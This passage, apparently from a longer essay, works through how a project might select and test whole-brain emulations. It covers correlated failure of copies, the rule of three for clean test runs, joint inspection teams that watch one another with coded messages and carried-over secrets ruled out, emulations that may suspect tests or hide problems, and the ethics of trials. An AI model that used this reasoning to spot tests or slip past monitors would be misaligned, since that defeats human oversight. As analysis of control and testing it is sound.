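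### Six people or six copies

Any selection process makes mistakes, and copying changes the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a project runs six emulations, each with a 5% chance of failing, through either breakdown or betrayal. If the six come from different people and fail independently, the chance that none fails is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance that at least one fails. The chance that all six fail is about one in 64 million.

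If the six are copies that always fail together, the chance that at least one fails is only 5%, but the chance that all six fail is also 5%. Real copies would probably fall between this case and full independence, because they would start out identical and then have different experiences. In the middle row of the next table, there is a 2% chance of a shared fault that ruins all six, and the rest of the risk is independent.

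| How the six fail | At least one fails | All six fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 26% | 1 in 64 million |
| Partly from a shared fault | 19% | 2% |
| Always together | 5% | 5% |

The average number of failures is the same in every row, 0.3 out of six. The best row depends on what a failure can do. If each emulation alone could cause a catastrophe, six copies would be safer than six different people, because the chance of at least one failure would be lower. If the emulations are there to check one another, different people would be much safer, since one honest member could raise the alarm.

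Using different templates would not guarantee independent failures either. Littlewood and Povyakalo point out in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* that nobody can be certain a system's two software channels will fail independently. Emulations of six different people might all run on the same software, and a fault in its model of mood could affect every one of them. The same selectors would also have chosen all six, perhaps with the same prejudice.

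Shulman describes how different groups of copies might watch one another. Two rival powers could form joint inspection teams from copies of each side's emulations. Every member would see the same evidence and have its own way to alert the outside world. The teams could send only short, public messages, to prevent them from communicating in code, and would be regularly reset to a saved state so that they could not carry secrets home. An emulation project could use a similar arrangement within a single organisation if its templates differed in the relevant ways.

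### Three hundred clean runs

A project could run a template's emulation hundreds of times before trusting it with anything, a kind of trial that no crew can have. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for judging a record with no adverse events. If a complication has never happened in n operations, and n is more than 30, they can be 95% confident that its rate is no higher than about 3/n.

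If an emulation failed in 1% of runs, the chance of 300 runs in a row without a failure would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So after 300 clean runs we could be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. 300 emulations running side by side at a thousandfold speed-up could each live through a year in under nine hours.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which they may not be. If the software had no random element and operators started the same saved state 300 times with the same inputs, they would see the same run 300 times and learn no more than from one. They would have to vary the tasks, companions and news from outside. If they used 30 different situations and ran ten near-identical versions of each, the limit would be closer to 10% than to 1%.

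The result also applies only to the conditions that the testers tried. Three hundred weeks without a failure are weak evidence of how an emulation would behave in its tenth year, and even 300 years would be weak evidence of how it would behave during an hour with power if it had none in the tests. A true failure rate of 1% could also be far too high, because a project that ran 10,000 copies under the same conditions should expect about 100 failures.

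A template's clean record is weaker evidence of reliability when the template was picked from a large field. If a project tested 100 templates, each with a true failure rate of 1%, about five would get through 300 runs without a failure by luck. The project could check for this by giving those five another 300 runs each in new situations.

Engineers face a harder version of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* cites a requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand emulations running at a thousand times normal speed could log those hours in about four months. But they would all share one template, and nobody could be sure that the tests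 had included the situation that would corrupt it.

Repeated trials would be well suited to testing whether problems in a crew come from the person or the surroundings, a question that crew researchers have struggled with. A project could run the same saved state under a good leader and a bad one, or with and without a friend, and compare the results. But as long as scanning kills the template, trials could decide only which of the scanned people to run. The project would still have to choose whom to scan by the older methods of interviews, records and observation.

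### What a trial does to its subject

Restoring an emulation to its saved state between trials would give it less reason to suspect a test, because it wouldn't remember earlier tests. But it would still remember agreeing to be scanned by people who intended to test it, so it might doubt that any offer of power was real.

The operators could make the deception more convincing, but a project needs its emulations to report problems honestly, and emulations that knew their operators had staged elaborate lies might not be honest in return. Fear of deletion could also keep an emulation from reporting problems, much as fear of losing a flight has kept astronauts quiet.

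Shulman suggests inspecting the software directly, which would not depend on the emulation's honesty. But researchers would have to recognise loyalty or deceit in the activity of billions of simulated neurons, and they could have a complete model of a brain without understanding it well enough to do that. Until they can, the most informative tests may be small ones with real stakes, such as giving an emulation control of a small budget and seeing what it does.

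Trials could also harm their subjects. If a template has a 5% chance of breaking down in a year of isolation, 300 trial years would produce about 15 breakdowns, each in a mind that may be able to suffer. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let a space agency isolate 300 people to measure how often they break down. Anders Sandberg told Gizmodo that emulations might have rights and yet lead lives not worth experiencing, or be unable to express their wishes. A project that relied on emulations to complain could therefore miss the worst cases. Cision's *Can software suffer?* lists questions from Sandberg's work, including when it would be right to end or revive an emulation. A project would have to answer that question before its first trial, because every trial has to end.

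A project could reduce the harm by starting with short, pleasant runs, stopping at the first sign of distress, and letting any copy end its own trial. These rules would make the trials less informative about extreme conditions, since nobody would learn what happens after distress begins. That may be a reason to keep emulations out of extreme conditions rather than to test them there.

The need for consent would limit who could be chosen. Some volunteers would agree to be scanned but refuse to let anyone run hundreds of copies through staged crises. If the project accepted only people who agreed to everything, it might favour those who care least about what happens to their copies. Some of them would have thoughtful reasons, such as their view of personal identity. Others might not mind if somebody else suffers, and the project would need to tell the two groups apart before it gave them any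 power.
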